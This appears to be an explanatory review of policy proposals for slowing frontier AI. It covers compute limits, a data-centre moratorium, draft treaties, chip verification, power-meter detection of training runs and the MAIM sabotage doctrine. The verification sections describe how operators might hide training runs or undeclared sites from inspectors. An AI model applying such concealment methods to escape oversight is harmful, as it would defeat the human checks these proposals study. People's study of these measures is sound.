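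Anthropic has started with smaller steps of its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will try a 14-day waiting period and has delayed the pretraining (the main phase of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

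In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives median estimates of these measures' effects from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this last delay.

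The last result seems less surprising given that Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its other research. Its chips could run experiments in the meantime, and the later run would benefit from what the researchers learned. The estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small model improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

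Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. The AI Futures Project had proposed a version of this in August. Each company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers, and perhaps 25 per cent for safety research whose code and results it publishes. The remaining 5 per cent could go to secret work on making models more capable. Having to publish would remove much of a company's incentive to disguise capabilities work as safety research, because competitors could use the results too.

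For a company like OpenAI, which used about half its compute for research and development in 2025, this would cut research and development compute roughly tenfold. Five per cent of its compute stock at the end of that year was 87,000 H100e. Even if the company ran no experiments, a 90-day training run on those chips would use about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly half the training compute of Grok 4.

However, a fixed limit on the share allows more research compute as the company's stock grows. If the stock kept growing fourfold a year, 5 per cent of it would equal the company's original research compute after about 20 months. To hold research compute down for longer, the government would have to keep lowering the permitted share or also limit the supply of chips. The rule would also leave the companies' ranking unchanged, since those with larger stocks could still use more compute for research.

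The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, prefers to prepare limits now and apply them only if research automation passes a defined level of risk. IFP would then encourage companies to move compute from the risky research to serving models and developing applications. Little would be lost under this approach if the risks turned out to be small. But somebody has to recognise in time that the threshold has been reached, and AI research could be moving very quickly by then.

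Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a stronger measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

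This bill mainly regulates models and their development. Hardware appears in the summary only as a subject of export controls, one way to prevent superintelligence in other countries. A ban based on a model's abilities is hard to enforce before training, because nobody knows exactly what those abilities will be until the model exists. The pause on development avoids that problem, but inspectors would still need a way to check that companies had stopped.

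### A moratorium on data centres

Sanders had already introduced a bill that acts directly on hardware. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), dated 25 March, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres from the day it became law. The halt would last until Congress passed further laws and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, protect workers from displacement, prevent data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills and let communities reject a project.

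The bill covers any site used to develop or operate AI models "at scale". It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to one rack. A Blackwell rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, so any large modern AI site would qualify. Twenty megawatts is enough for roughly 14,500 H100s or, in a site built to Nvidia's design, 8,000 Rubins. Those Rubins count as about 70,000 H100e at 8 bits.

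The bill would probably stop developers from refitting old sites with faster chips, because it forbids upgrades as well as new buildings and counts server racks as part of the data centre. Developers could still use the chips they had for any purpose, including a much larger training run. The effect on the largest runs could therefore take a year or more to appear, even though construction would stop immediately.

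Critics often object that companies will rush to build before an announced limit takes effect. The Senate bill would weaken that incentive because projects under way could not "proceed" after enactment. Only chips already running would be safe, so companies would mainly hurry to install chips they had already bought. A law that exempted projects under construction would give developers a much stronger reason to break ground early.

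Developers might also build abroad. The bill would forbid exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. This would cut off most foreign sites that depend on American chips, but China could still build with Huawei chips. The ban would also cover close allies until they passed similar laws, and foreign buyers would have a strong reason to look for other suppliers.

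Companies that had the most chips when the bill was enacted would gain an advantage over newcomers. xAI became a competitor by building Colossus 1 in four months, which the bill would have prohibited. A newcomer could still rent chips, but the owners could charge more for them because nobody could add capacity.

The bill would therefore be a blunt way to slow AI training. It would restrict the supply of existing AI services as much as the training of new models, and many of its conditions concern jobs, pollution and electricity bills. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* cites broad bans on new data centres as an example of the poorly reasoned measures that a political backlash could produce. The bill's main strength is that it would be easy to enforce, because the Energy Secretary could inspect sites and demand documents, and anybody with satellite images could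 see whether construction had stopped.

### Compute thresholds and draft treaties

A compute threshold is a more targeted limit that forbids or regulates training runs above a certain number of FLOP. A developer can calculate a run's FLOP before starting it. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set such thresholds: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre (2023), and the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025).

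| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Licence or monitoring above | Grok 4's compute as a multiple of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 500 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | 50 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 0.5 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 0.5 |

The two highest limits on training runs would have allowed every run known by mid-2026, though many would have needed a licence. Miotti et al. and Aguirre also cap the speed of a single cluster, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second respectively, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at 16 bits. xAI's first cluster reached the higher cap in September 2024, so the caps on clusters would restrict developers much more than the caps on runs.

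The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that finds existing chips, registers new ones and monitors how owners use them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100 equivalents together outside a monitored site. A single unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, running at 40 per cent of peak, would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the treaty bans training runs.

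Better algorithms weaken any fixed compute limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 after five years to keep blocking the same ability. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate. But a lower limit covers many more companies and universities, and eventually it would reach ordinary computers.

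Limiting chips does not necessarily stop algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute each took to develop. Among improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year, so a tight cap might block some of them. But the paper concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress much.

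Barnett also co-wrote the draft treaty, which would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think this ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the plan, because ideas are much easier to hide than factories, but without it the hardware limits would gradually become less effective.

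### Checking compliance

The case for building verification around computing power is that frontier AI needs a lot of it, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, and that very few factories make the necessary chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three tasks: registering new chips as they leave the factory, checking what owners do with registered chips, and finding undeclared chips.

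Proponents consider the factory stage manageable because few companies make the parts. Inspectors would follow each chip through packaging and testing to a monitored site. If a factory refused to cooperate, the parties could stop supplying it.

A register is useful only if the chips stay where their owners say they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests ways to check the location of exported chips. Officials could inspect a data centre by video, or choose chips at random and ask the owner to return them at short notice. An owner who had diverted the chips would have trouble producing them. Export enforcement could test these methods before a treaty depended on them.

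Inspectors can also visit data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as feasible now and notes that nuclear inspectors combine them with cameras and material accounts. But inspections take a lot of staff and cannot show what happens between visits. To cover that time, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record a digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic.

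None of this reveals an undeclared site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise stresses that checks on chip use are only as good as their coverage of the total stock. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, but are much less reliable below that size. Inspectors could not rule out a site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government were actively concealing it. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study based on public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

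The difficulty of verification therefore depends heavily on the threshold. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak would pass 10^24 FLOP in about three days but would need eight years to reach 10^27. The stricter limit of 10^24 is safer in principle but much harder to check. Better chips make verification harder still, because 10 megawatts would support about 4,000 Rubins, equivalent to roughly 35,000 H100s at 8 bits.

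### Detecting training from a power meter

At a declared site, a power meter could help inspectors tell training from other work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea in October. In each training step, the chips first calculate, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. Serving customers doesn't produce this pattern because requests arrive at different times and need different amounts of work.

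The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so a test for one exact frequency misses it. Kimpson and colleagues used a Viterbi tracker, an algorithm that finds the most likely path of a changing signal through noise. Researchers already use such trackers in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves.

The tracker was tested on simulated five-minute recordings from a data centre. In half of them, one large training run used most of the power, and in the other half the same site was serving a model. Smaller training jobs ran in the background in both. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the tracker detected at least 96 per cent of the large runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of the other recordings. The meter has to take at least two readings a second but can sit at the edge of the site, outside the operator's control.

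A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is too high for judging each five-minute recording separately, because an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day. When a full day's recordings were combined, the tracker caught at least 87 per cent of runs, even against the most effective of eight attempts at concealment, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. In small-scale tests, the operator also needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train an equally good model while using that form of concealment. If training compute grows at its usual rate of fivefold a year, this is equivalent to losing about five to ten months of growth.

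These results are promising for a cheap instrument, but they come entirely from simulated data. The obvious next step is a trial at a real data centre with many chips. The meter also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can set it off. An alarm would therefore justify inspecting a site but would not prove that its operator had broken a rule.

The method could support a ban on all large training at a site, because even one detected run would be a breach. It would be less useful for enforcing a FLOP threshold, since the rhythm does not show how much arithmetic a run has used. In the simulated site, the main workload had nine tenths of the peak power for AI work, whereas enforcing a rule that 70 per cent of compute must serve customers would require measuring mixed work, which is harder.

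### Data centres as military targets

If verification fails, a government that fears a rival's AI project might try to stop it by force. A large site is usually visible long before it opens, which gives the government time to prepare. In 2026 Iran struck data centres in the Gulf, which showed that a government would treat them as military targets, although the strikes were part of a wider war and did not target AI training.

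In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this danger could keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, so its rivals would rather sabotage its project than let it succeed. They could start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. If every government expects this, none gains by racing ahead alone, and all have a reason to negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments make the steps of escalation clear and build large data centres away from cities.

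The physical facts partly support the argument. Large sites cannot be moved, and replacing one would usually take two years or more, so the threat of sabotage could discourage a government from relying on one enormous site.

Critics, including Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is unmistakable, but there is no agreed sign that a country is about to build superintelligence. Progress may come from a better algorithm or from moving existing chips to a new training run, and neither requires construction. A government might therefore attack too late, or attack a project that was no threat.

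Sabotage might also fail to stop the project. At the end of 2025, Abilene had about a seventh of OpenAI's chips, and a developer can keep copies of its models elsewhere. Another objection is that nuclear deterrence works by making a first strike pointless, whereas MAIM depends on a government being willing to strike first. Striking a nuclear power could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. Fear of attack could also encourage governments to disperse or hide their chips, making a treaty harder to verify.

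The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would not remove the threat of force. Members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that broke the agreement, but they could go further to disrupt its project. The plan lets existing chips keep running under supervision, so a country that expelled the inspectors could start a large run quickly. With a million H100e at 40 per cent of peak speed, it would pass 10^27 FLOP in about a month. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties instead dismantled the chips and the factories. That would give the other countries much more time to respond, but the world would lose the AI services that the treaty is meant to preserve.
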